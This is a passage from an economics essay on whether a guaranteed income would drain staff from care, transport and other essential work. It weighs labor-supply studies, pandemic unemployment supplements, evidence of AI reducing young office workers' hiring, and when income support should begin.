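Many people want to work even when they do not need the wage. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without ordinary jobs, notes that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. OpenResearch found that its payments made recipients see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, although they worked slightly less.

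The clearest test of this motive comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive weekly cash, work that paid the same amount, or neither. Employment improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. When offered the chance to keep working for a time without pay, 66 percent of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to do so.

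The experiment shows that a job can be worth more than its wage even to very poor people. But the refugees had few other ways to fill their days. A care aide in Ohio who stops working can see friends, study or look after her grandchildren, or she can find purpose in an easier job. So the experiment is better evidence that people will want some job than that they will stay in a hard one. Wanting to work would help keep care homes staffed only if aides value caring for people in particular, as many probably do.

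Training and licenses also keep people in their jobs. A nurse who leaves for several years may have to requalify and loses her place on the pay scale. An aide studying to become a nurse has a reason to stay that a fruit picker usually lacks. Cash can also help people enter these careers, as Economic Security Project's examples of newly trained nursing assistants suggest.

But the training that discourages a nurse from leaving also makes her hard to replace. In the 1990s, Denmark introduced a program that let parents of young children take up to a year of leave with a public benefit. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, found that the program reduced the number of nurses at work by 12 percent, because so many took leave and hospitals could not replace them. Deaths among nursing home residents aged 85 and over rose by 13 percent.

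The Danish program shows the risk of any policy that pays people for time away from work, but a guaranteed income would pose less risk. Parents received the Danish benefit only while they were on leave, and they could return to their jobs afterward. An unconditional payment would also have gone to nurses who stayed. Still, a general benefit unintentionally harmed nursing homes because it suited their workforce, which was made up mostly of women, many of them mothers.

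### How nurses and aides respond to pay

If a payment draws people out of care work, higher wages might draw them back. Research on nurses suggests this can be slow. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010), in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, studied a change in how US veterans' hospitals set nurses' pay, which raised wages more at some hospitals than at others. A 10 percent raise attracted only about 1 percent more nurses to a hospital in the short run.

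That figure would normally be higher for one hospital than for a whole country, because a single hospital can recruit from its neighbors. Over a longer period, though, people can train as nurses or return to the profession. In *Nurses' Labour Supply Elasticities* (2014), Hanel, Kalb and Scott included people in Australia who held nursing qualifications but worked in other occupations or not at all, and found a larger response to pay than earlier research, which had mostly looked at the hours of working nurses.

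Care aides need far less training, so a raise can bring in new ones faster. Ruffini (2022), in *Worker Earnings, Service Quality, and Firm Profitability*, found that higher minimum wages led more low-paid nursing home staff to stay, and that fewer residents died. The homes stayed profitable by attracting more residents who paid for their own care and by charging them more. A home whose residents all depend on public funding does not have that option.

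### What happened when unemployment paid more than work

During the pandemic, the US government came close to running an experiment on low-paid workers when it added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from the spring of 2020 until the end of July. It then added $300 a week from around the start of 2021 until early September. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* that, with the $600 supplement, 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned in their old jobs.

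These supplements gave people a much stronger reason to stay out of work than a guaranteed income of the same size would. The table shows why, using the example of an aide whose job pays $700 a week and whose state replaces half of lost wages.

| Weekly support | Income without the job | Income with the job | Gain from taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment benefit | $350 | $700 | $350 |
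| Benefit plus $600 | $950 | $700 | −$250 |
| Benefit plus $300 | $650 | $700 | $50 |
| Guaranteed income of $300, no benefit | $300 | $1,000 | $700 |

With the $600 supplement, she would lose $250 a week by going back to work. With a guaranteed income, she would keep the payment and gain her whole wage, so only the income effect would give her a reason to work less.

Vivalt and colleagues estimate that a typical participant in the OpenResearch trial who lost a job would ordinarily get about $200 a week in unemployment benefits, close to the weekly value of the trial's payment. They cite a review of 52 studies by Cohen and Ganong, in which a 10 percent increase in weekly benefits lengthened unemployment by about 3 percent. The trial's payment lengthened spells without work by much less than these studies would imply for a benefit of that size. One likely reason is that recipients kept the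 payment when they found a job.

The response to the $600 supplement was surprisingly small given how strong the incentive was. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used bank records to follow people as the supplements started and stopped. Recipients spent much more but found jobs only slightly more slowly, and the slowdown was much smaller than pre-pandemic research would have predicted. Jobs were scarce in 2020, many people were waiting for their old employer to reopen, and recipients knew the supplement was temporary.

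The response looks larger in 2021, when employers were hiring again. About half of the states ended the $300 supplement in June or July, before the national deadline. Most of them also ended benefits for the self-employed and the long-term unemployed. In *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* (2021), Holzer, Hubbard and Strain compared these states with the rest. Among people aged 25 to 54, the rate at which unemployed people moved into work rose by about two-thirds after the early cutoff. For example, if 15 of every 100 unemployed people had been finding work each month, an increase of that size would raise the number to 25.

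Two facts help reconcile the studies. Many people in the states that stopped early lost their entire benefit, not just $300 of it, and people with no income have to take whatever work is available. Job openings were also plentiful by then. During an AI transition, hospitals and farms might have many vacancies while offices had few, so the 2021 result is probably the better guide for essential employers. That result applies to benefits that people lose when they start work. A guaranteed income that they keep should slow hiring much less.

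A guaranteed income would also support an aide who quit her job, whereas the pandemic supplements did not, because people who quit voluntarily generally could not claim unemployment benefits. The pandemic evidence is therefore about filling vacancies, and is little help in predicting how many existing staff would resign.

Staffing levels after the benefits ended also suggest that the benefits did not cause every shortage. Payroll figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show that nursing homes employed over 10 percent fewer people in early 2022 than before the pandemic, several months after the last supplement ended. Infections, exhaustion, falling numbers of residents and competition from other employers all contributed. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid American workers after the pandemic, as many young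 people without degrees moved to better-paying jobs. Restaurants could raise their prices to keep cooks, but nursing homes that relied on public funding had to wait for the government to increase it.

### A worked example of who sets the pay

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A sector employs 10,000 people, and a guaranteed income leads 6 percent of them to leave if pay stays the same. Each 1 percent increase in pay attracts 1 percent more workers, a supply elasticity of 1. Each 1 percent increase also leads employers to cut 0.3 percent of jobs, a demand elasticity of 0.3, because some customers can no longer afford the service. Pay rises until the number of people willing to work matches the number of jobs:

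rise in pay = 6 ÷ (1 + 0.3) = 4.6 percent

fall in employment = 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.4 percent

At the old wage, 600 people would have left the sector. Because the wage rises, some of them stay and others join from outside, so the sector ends up with only 140 fewer workers than it started with. If a public payer holds wages fixed, the sector loses all 600.

The next table adds cases in which workers respond less to pay. The supply elasticity of 0.1 matches the short-run estimate for veterans' hospitals.

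| Case | Rise in pay | Workers lost | Change in total wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible pay, supply elasticity of 1 | 4.6% | 140 | +3% |
| Flexible pay, supply elasticity of 0.5 | 7.5% | 225 | +5% |
| Flexible pay, supply elasticity of 0.1 | 15% | 450 | +10% |
| Fixed pay | 0% | 600 | −6% |

Flexible pay solves most of the problem for jobs that people can learn quickly, but much less of it for jobs that take years of training. A hospital that raised nurses' wages by 15 percent could still lose three-quarters as many nurses as it would have without the raise, at least at first. If pay is fixed, the payer saves 6 percent of the wage bill while patients wait, so the shortage doesn't show up as a problem in its budget.

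The example probably overstates how well flexible pay would work if everyone received the payment. Some of the workers a raise attracts come from other jobs, and if shops and warehouses are also losing staff, they will raise their own wages to keep them. Small trials cannot show how large this effect is, as Price and Song acknowledge for Seattle and Denver.

Economists also disagree about whether pay would rise at all. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) describes two opposing views in a summary of research on how employers in Dauphin reacted to Mincome. One is that a guaranteed income makes workers scarcer and raises wages. The other is that it subsidizes employers, because people who already have some income can afford to accept low pay. If the second view were right for care work, more people might take the jobs at existing wages, and the initial loss of 6 percent would be smaller or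 would not happen.

The rules on pay affect staffing as much as people's willingness to work does. With a supply elasticity of 1, a sector that can raise wages freely loses 2.8 percent of its workers when the payment would have driven out 12 percent at the old wage. A sector with frozen wages loses slightly more, 3 percent, when the payment would drive out only 3 percent at that wage. In the United States, most nursing home residents rely on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and state governments set the rates it pays. If two states with equally committed aides introduced the same guaranteed income, nursing homes might be unable to staff their wards only in the state that left its Medicaid rates unchanged.

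## Is AI displacing essential work, and can displaced workers fill it?

If a care aide quits after a guaranteed income begins, an office worker who has lost her job to AI might take her place. This can happen often only if AI displaces many people and those people are able and willing to do care work.

In late 2026 the United States did not have many displaced office workers. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The clearest sign of displacement is among people in their early twenties, mostly because employers did not hire them rather than because they lost jobs.

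### Young people whom employers did not hire

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same group of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and splits them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Only about half of that gap comes from job losses, and the other half comes from growth in the other three groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total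 employment at the firms in the data rose by 6 percent.

Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Junior staff leave all the time, so a firm that stops replacing them soon has fewer without dismissing anyone. The graduates who would have had those jobs lose out, but they do not appear in layoff counts, and many have not worked long enough to claim unemployment benefits.

European data look similar. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study of Sweden's whole workforce up to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5 percent in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts also ended,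 and firms that used AI intensively had about the same change in total staff as other firms.

In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs AI seemed most likely to replace. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports Statistics Canada's comparison of the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in the low-exposure jobs and from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs that seemed most replaceable. Tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth could all have contributed to the decline across both groups. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had exceeded 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so the decline may have come from firms hiring too many programmers during the pandemic.

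The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Since 2019, the risk of unemployment has risen in occupations highly exposed to AI because people in them take longer to find work. The rate at which they lose or leave jobs has stayed close to that in other occupations.

The American gap may also be larger than AI's actual effect. It shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's payroll data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy between the data sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, so the payroll data are a weak guide to hospitals in particular.

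But the gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers in the United States, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

In the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues already found that employment of nursing aides was stable or growing at every age.

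Call centers are the best place to look for losses among established workers, because chatbots now handle many of the same questions. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment has fallen 5.3 percent from its peak in December 2023. But the decline is uneven. In the Philippines, call center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In the United States, employment has fallen among young customer service representatives but stayed fairly stable or grown among older ones, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

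### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Much larger numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, or 28 percent of the month's total. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on Challenger's figures, gives 142,393 for the first eleven months of the year, up 160 percent from a year earlier.

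The November figure was more than 16 times October's, which means employers attributed at most about 1,300 cuts to AI in October. AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. The count follows announcements, so a single large company can dominate a month. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products led all industries that month with 16,807 cuts, and Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of both totals, although most of the affected workers may stay for several more years and some will retire in the meantime.

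The reason a company gives for job cuts is also unreliable, because investors may react better if it says it is adopting AI than if it admits to weak sales or excessive hiring. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), both Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast say a layoff plan has to specify the work AI changes.

The count could also be too low because it leaves out graduates who were never hired, workers whose contracts ended, and cuts by employers who would rather not mention AI. American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Even so, at that rate, the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI amount to less than 1 percent of layoffs. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower through November than in the same months of 2025.

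Essential industries have also cut jobs, though often for reasons other than AI. Health care companies, including makers of medical products, announced 7,345 job cuts in November, and Blumenfeld links cuts in the sector to changes in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Transportation companies announced 45,685 cuts in eleven months, almost three times as many as a year earlier. A hospital can be short of nurses and still cut staff if its funding falls, so neither layoffs nor vacancies alone show how much care people need.

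### What exposure measures leave out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their main measure of exposure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). Its raters, including the AI model GPT-4, went through the tasks in each occupation and asked whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this on its own, and half if it would need extra software:

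exposure = (tasks exposed directly + 0.5 × tasks exposed with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an insurance clerk has ten equally important tasks. A language model could halve the time for three of them on its own and for four more with software that connects it to the company's records. Each of those four counts as half a task, so the clerk's exposure is (3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 50 percent.

Clerks, programmers and translators score high on exposure to AI. The raters found no exposed tasks for power-line repairers, slaughterhouse workers, short-order cooks and operators of farm machinery. Nurses are in between, because they treat patients but also write a great deal.

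These scores cover only language models. Truck drivers score low because a language model can't drive, but a self-driving system could take over nearly the whole job. A low score for power-line repairers is good evidence that language models won't replace them, but almost no evidence about whether robots will.

A moderate score for nurses can help a hospital, because AI could free some of their time. Hendrich, Chow and colleagues timed nurses in *A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (2008) and found that documentation took up about 35 percent of their working time. If AI reduced that by a third, it would free about 12 percent of nurses' time. By comparison, a $1,000 monthly payment might lead 7 percent of workers in households living on $30,000 to leave work. This comparison overstates AI's benefit, because hospital records have changed since 2008, someone has to check what the software writes,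 and minutes saved throughout the day don't give the hospital another nurse for a Sunday night shift. AI would save far less time for care aides, who spend most of the day washing, lifting and feeding people.

### How fast AI is learning remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

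That is a sixteenfold rise in a little over a year, while total employment in the most exposed occupations barely changed. Firms take time to reorganize, and jobs involve meetings, clients and responsibility for mistakes, which freelance projects mostly leave out. But employment may not keep responding this slowly. If these systems become reliable enough to use without checking their work, employers could cut office jobs faster in 2027 or 2028 than they have since 2022.

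### Robots in driving, warehouses, farms and care

Automation has gone furthest in driving. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Long highway trips in good weather are the easiest part of trucking to automate. Someone who delivers oxygen cylinders to homes also has to carry them indoors, and a driver who takes patients to dialysis often has to help them from the front door to the seat. Within a few years, machines could fill some of the transport vacancies left by a guaranteed income, mostly on predictable routes.

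Amazon, which then employed about 1.5 million people, announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Robots carry shelves and sort parcels, and newer models with touch sensors can also pick many of the items. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. As with young office workers, this displacement would reduce hiring without producing layoffs. Blumenfeld counts 21,355 announced cuts in warehousing in the first eleven months of 2026, 77 percent fewer than a year earlier. Food warehouses could use the same machines, but smaller operators may be unable to afford them.

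How much farm work machines can do depends on what the farm produces. Combines have harvested grain for generations, and robots milk cows on many dairy farms. But strawberries bruise easily, ripen at different times and are often hidden under leaves, so growers have relied on people to pick them. A shortage of pickers can ruin a crop in a week, and designing and buying a machine takes far longer.

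Japan has tried harder than any other country to bring robots into care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) uses differences between regional subsidies to estimate how adopting robots, such as lifting aids and monitoring systems, affected nursing homes. The homes employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright spent months in a Japanese care home and found that the machines gave staff extra work, because they had to move, set up and supervise them.

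Neither study found that robots replaced aides. But both examined machines built before today's AI, so they are weak evidence of what a care robot could do in 2030. Their more useful finding for the next few years is that equipment can make the job bearable for longer. If a lift spares an aide's back, she may stay in the job even with a guaranteed income.

Repairing power lines and water mains is hard to automate because no two faults are alike and crews work outdoors, often during storms. Drones can find a broken line, but a crew has to fix it. The fifth premise, that machines can't yet fill the gap, therefore holds well for bathing patients and repairing power lines, partly for warehouses, and less each year for driving.

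### How many workers health and care will need

Official projections show shortages even without any new payment. In its November 2024 *Nurse Workforce Projections*, the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects a shortage of about 208,000 registered nurses in 2037, or 6 percent of the number needed. It also projects a shortage of about 302,000 licensed practical nurses, or 36 percent. Licensed practical nurses have about a year of training and do much of the nursing in care homes.

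BLS projects that the number of home health and personal care aides, about 4.3 million in 2024, will grow by 740,000 over ten years. It expects about 766,000 openings a year, roughly ten times the yearly growth, because so many aides change occupation or leave the labor force. Employers would therefore benefit more from keeping aides a little longer than from any plausible drop in demand.

Germany's statistical office projected in January 2024 that the country would need 2.15 million nursing and care workers by 2049, up from 1.62 million in 2019. It expected a shortfall of 690,000 if people of each age keep entering care work at the same rate, and 280,000 if recent gains in recruitment continue. The World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries, where rich countries often recruit nurses.

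The German range shows how much these forecasts depend on recruitment, which a guaranteed income and AI might change. HRSA's main projection assumes that people keep using care, and hospitals keep staffing it, much as they do now, so it is best read as the gap that would open if nothing adjusted. Wages would normally rise before 36 percent of practical nursing posts were vacant, unless public payers refused to fund the increase.

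### Who could move into these jobs

Exposure to AI is not enough to predict who would struggle after losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates how well workers in 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce, could cope, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and the jobs available nearby. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average ability to adapt.

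Another 6.1 million workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. They are mainly clerical and administrative workers, and 86 percent are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution.

The index measures how easily people could change jobs, not whether they would accept care work. A laid-off lawyer with savings scores well partly because she can afford to wait for another professional job. A secretary with no savings has to take whatever job is available, which may be at a nearby nursing home. The workers who score as least adaptable could therefore be the most likely to take care jobs, unless a guaranteed income lets them wait too.

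Some of the factors that make these workers vulnerable also make care work difficult for them. A 60-year-old receptionist may not be able to lift patients, and in a town with few employers the nearest hospital could be an hour away. The index has only one average score for each occupation, so it can't be used to tell which secretaries could do care work.

Pay is another obstacle. Median pay for administrative assistants was $47,460 in May 2024, according to BLS. The table compares that with pay in several essential jobs.

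| Job | Median yearly pay | Compared with an administrative assistant | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | $34,900 | −26% | Days to weeks |
| Nursing assistant | $39,530 | −17% | A course of at least 75 hours |
| Heavy truck driver | $57,440 | +21% | Several weeks and a commercial license |
| Licensed practical nurse | $62,340 | +31% | About a year and a license |
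| Registered nurse | $93,600 | +97% | Two to four years and a license |

The jobs a displaced worker could start within a month mostly pay less, while the better-paid ones take longer to enter, require a license, or both. Roughly 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification, according to Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026). Licensing can delay someone who is already competent, such as a nurse moving between states, but shortening a nurse's training could put patients at risk.

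A guaranteed income of $12,000 a year would almost make up for the $12,560 pay cut she would take by becoming a home care aide. But she would get the same $12,000 if she kept looking for office work, so the payment would make both choices easier. It could also support her through a year of training as a practical nurse, after which she would earn more than before. The trials are not encouraging here, since OpenResearch's recipients took longer to find work and ended up in jobs much like the control group's.

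### What displaced workers did in the past

The mechanization of telephone exchanges is a close historical parallel because it affected a common office job held mostly by young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the American telephone network, and most operators' jobs disappeared. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times and uses census records to follow individual operators.

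Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before. They became secretaries and typists or took service jobs, some of them in kinds of work that had barely existed before. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or not working.

A similar split would help essential employers today, since AI has so far mainly affected people who have not started a career. A 19-year-old who sees that law firms have stopped hiring paralegals can study nursing instead without losing seniority. Switching is harder for a 45-year-old paralegal whose mortgage is based on her salary. But many of the young women who would have become operators moved into other clerical work, and AI threatens much of that too. More people would therefore have to move into hands-on jobs this time, or into occupations that nobody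 has thought of yet.

Recent moves out of call centers follow the older workers' pattern. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. People tend to look first for jobs similar to the ones they know, even when there are fewer of them.

Nursing homes find it easier to hire when other jobs are scarce. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Stevens, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that staffing at American nursing homes rises when unemployment rises, and that fewer elderly people die then. This is the best evidence that displaced workers can fill care jobs, and it suggests that an AI recession could improve staffing even while making many families poorer.

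But past recessions hit construction, factories and restaurants hard, and many people who lost those jobs were used to physical work and modest pay. Laid-off accountants may respond differently. Those recessions also happened without a guaranteed income, so people running out of money had to take whatever work they could find. A generous payment would weaken the financial pressure that brought some of them into care work, although people who wanted the job would still take it.

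Displaced workers may also live far from the jobs that need filling. HRSA projects that in 2037 the shortage of registered nurses will be 13 percent outside metropolitan areas and 5 percent within them, while large employers of lawyers, programmers and analysts cluster in big cities. A laid-off analyst in Chicago is little help to a clinic in rural Montana unless she moves, and her partner may have to give up a job to move with her. Clerical workers are spread more widely because schools and local government offices in small towns need them too, so they are more likely than most exposed workers to live near the shortages.

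### How large and how fast the mismatch could be

If a $1,000 monthly payment led 7 percent of the 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in the United States to stop working, agencies would lose about 300,000 people. That would add the equivalent of nearly five months of ordinary openings to a sector that already struggles to fill them. Many aides live with other earners, so the actual loss would probably be smaller, and higher pay could bring back some of those who left.

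Suppose AI eliminated 5 percent of the 6.1 million most vulnerable clerical jobs each year, displacing about 300,000 people annually. If all of them became aides, the shortage of aides would close within a year. If one in three did, it would take three years, and if one in ten did, it would take ten, even before counting the growth in demand as the population ages. The timing therefore depends as much on the share who become aides as on the number displaced. Both the 5 percent and these shares are invented, because nobody has yet measured how many workers displaced by AI move into care.

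The speed of automation also affects who has to change occupations. Dynan and colleagues note that when demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and new ones enter other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs. Telephone exchanges automated over two decades, and many operators still ended up worse off. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months. If employment began to change at anything like that pace, far more workers would have to switch occupations mid-career.

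Some essential occupations can take in displaced workers faster than others. A home care agency can train a new aide in a few weeks. Someone who starts a nursing degree in January 2027 will usually qualify in 2029 or later, though an accelerated program for people with a degree in another subject can qualify them in 2028. Both routes require an open place at a college. A wave of office layoffs could therefore ease the shortage of aides within months but do little about the shortage of nurses for a year or more.

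## Should income support come before, during or after displacement?

A guaranteed income could lead two people to stop looking for work for the same reason, but the harm to others depends on the job. If one of 50 applicants for an insurance office job stops looking, it hardly matters, because someone else will take the job. But if a nursing home has advertised for an aide for three months and its only applicant stops looking, a shift stays empty, and the patients lose far more than the insurance office's customers would.

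Economists call a labor market slack when many people are looking for each vacancy, and tight when employers compete for few applicants. If AI displaces many people and makes the market slack, a payment that leads some people to stop working should do less harm than it would have earlier. This is the main economic reason to wait for displacement before paying income support.

### Why benefits can be higher when jobs are scarce

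The best-developed version of this argument concerns unemployment insurance. The United States makes its benefits more generous when unemployment is high, a policy that began after the recession of 1957 and 1958. In *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2018), Landais, Michaillat and Saez estimate that benefits should replace about 33 percent of lost pay in a boom and 50 percent in a slump.

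They start from a standard formula that weighs the protection benefits give against the job search they discourage. That formula treats the chance of finding a job as fixed, so they add a correction:

best replacement rate = standard rate + (effect of benefits on tightness × effect of tightness on welfare)

Tightness is the number of vacancies divided by the total effort people put into looking for work. In the theory paper that accompanies these estimates, Landais and colleagues describe two ways benefits can change it. If the number of jobs is more or less fixed, people who search less because of benefits make it easier for others to find work, which raises tightness. But benefits can also help workers bargain for higher wages, and employers may then create fewer jobs, which lowers it.

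To find out which effect is stronger, researchers compare two estimates of how benefits affect unemployment. Suppose higher benefits would add ten people to unemployment if everyone's chances of finding a job stayed the same, but they actually add only six. Then other job seekers took four of the jobs. Most evidence suggests that the actual increase is smaller, so benefits probably make it easier for the remaining job seekers to find work.

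Whether a tighter labor market is good for society depends on whether the economy is in a slump or a boom. Unemployment costs the government money and makes people poorer. Landais and colleagues put the unhappiness it causes, apart from the lost income, at 30 percent of the value a worker gets from an average wage. The one advantage of unemployment is that employers can hire easily. This advantage is worth little in a slump, so society gains if the market gets tighter. In a boom, society loses because firms already use many of their staff to recruit others.

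This result depends on the queue for jobs. The best benefit rate is the same in booms and slumps if benefits raise unemployment across the economy by as much as individual behavior alone would, and lower in slumps if they raise it by more.

### Does the argument apply to unconditional cash?

The queue works much the same way for cash. If a laid-off analyst uses a guaranteed income to take a year off, other analysts have a better chance of being hired. If an employed analyst quits, someone who wants the job can take it.

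Most of the money in a UBI goes to people who have not lost a job. If 8 of 100 workers are unemployed, 92 cents of every dollar paid to workers goes to those who still have jobs, including nursing home staff. A slump makes unemployment insurance less harmful and more useful. It also makes a UBI less harmful where jobs are scarce, but the money is no more useful than before to most recipients.

But a UBI discourages job search less than unemployment benefits of the same size do, so there is less of this harm for a slump to reduce.

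The bigger problem is that Landais and colleagues assume identical workers and identical firms, so any job seeker can fill any vacancy. This is reasonable in an ordinary recession, when a laid-off worker can often wait for similar jobs to return. But if AI has permanently taken over her occupation, the main loss to society when she stops searching is the chance that she would have moved into another occupation, perhaps one with a shortage of workers.

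### An example with two kinds of work

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A town has 100 workers, 20 of them in essential jobs. A payment to everyone leads 4 percent of each group to stop working, so 0.8 essential workers leave. (In a town 100 times larger, this would be 80 people.)

If AI has displaced 8 of the other 80 workers, a tenth of those 8 have to move into essential work to fill the gap. If AI has displaced nobody, essential employers can fill it only by raising pay enough to keep their staff or attract people from other jobs. The table shows the share of displaced workers who would have to move, both at this rate of leaving and if essential workers leave at twice the rate.

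| Workers displaced by AI | 4% of essential workers leave | 8% of essential workers leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody is available | Nobody is available |
| 2 | 40% must move | 80% must move |
| 8 | 10% must move | 20% must move |
| 16 | 5% must move | 10% must move |

One in ten is probably too low, because the payment affects the other jobs too. Of the 72 other workers who still have jobs, 4 percent, or about 2.9, also leave, and displaced workers may prefer those vacancies because the work is familiar. About 0.3 of the 8 displaced workers stop looking for work. If the rest fill all 2.9 vacancies, 4.8 people remain, and one in six of them would have to move into essential work.

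The example also shows how the market for care can be tight even when the economy is slack. With eight job seekers for 0.8 essential vacancies, there are ten people per vacancy. But if only 5 percent of them are willing and able to do the work, there are two vacancies for every suitable applicant. Unemployment of 8 percent would normally suggest that benefits should rise, which would be right for office workers. In care, the same formula implies that benefits should fall, because a payment that makes a tight market tighter does harm.

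Timing changes how long the gap lasts. Suppose AI displaces two people a year for four years, and one in ten of them moves into essential work within the year.

| When the payment starts | Essential jobs left empty | Support for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| In full, before displacement | 0.8 at first, falling to zero after four years | Full payment from the start |
| In four yearly steps, as displacement happens | None | A quarter of the payment after one year, rising to all of it after four |
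| In full, after four years | None | Nothing for up to four years |

Paying in steps works best here because people leave essential jobs no faster than others arrive, but this result relies on some generous assumptions. If new staff need two years of training, paying in steps leaves up to 0.4 jobs empty, which is half the initial gap when income support is paid in full from the start. Paying late avoids a gap only if employers hire the newcomers before their current staff leave, which is plausible where they already have vacancies.

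### Slowing automation while people adjust

Governments could also change the speed of displacement. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast because displaced workers are slow to find new kinds of work and cannot borrow enough in the meantime. A clerk, for example, might need three years of retraining and junior jobs before she earns as much as she used to. She could spread the loss over the rest of her career if a bank would lend against her future pay, but without a loan she has to cut her spending right away. Beraja and Zorzi explain that the firm replacing her has no reason to take this hardship into account.

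"Inefficient Automation," by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, concludes that the government should slow automation with a tax even if it does not want to redistribute income. In the paper's model, the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent, and slowing automation still brings substantial gains when social insurance is generous. The tax would be temporary because after about 40 years, displaced workers would have found new jobs or retired, and younger people would have chosen their occupations knowing what machines can do.

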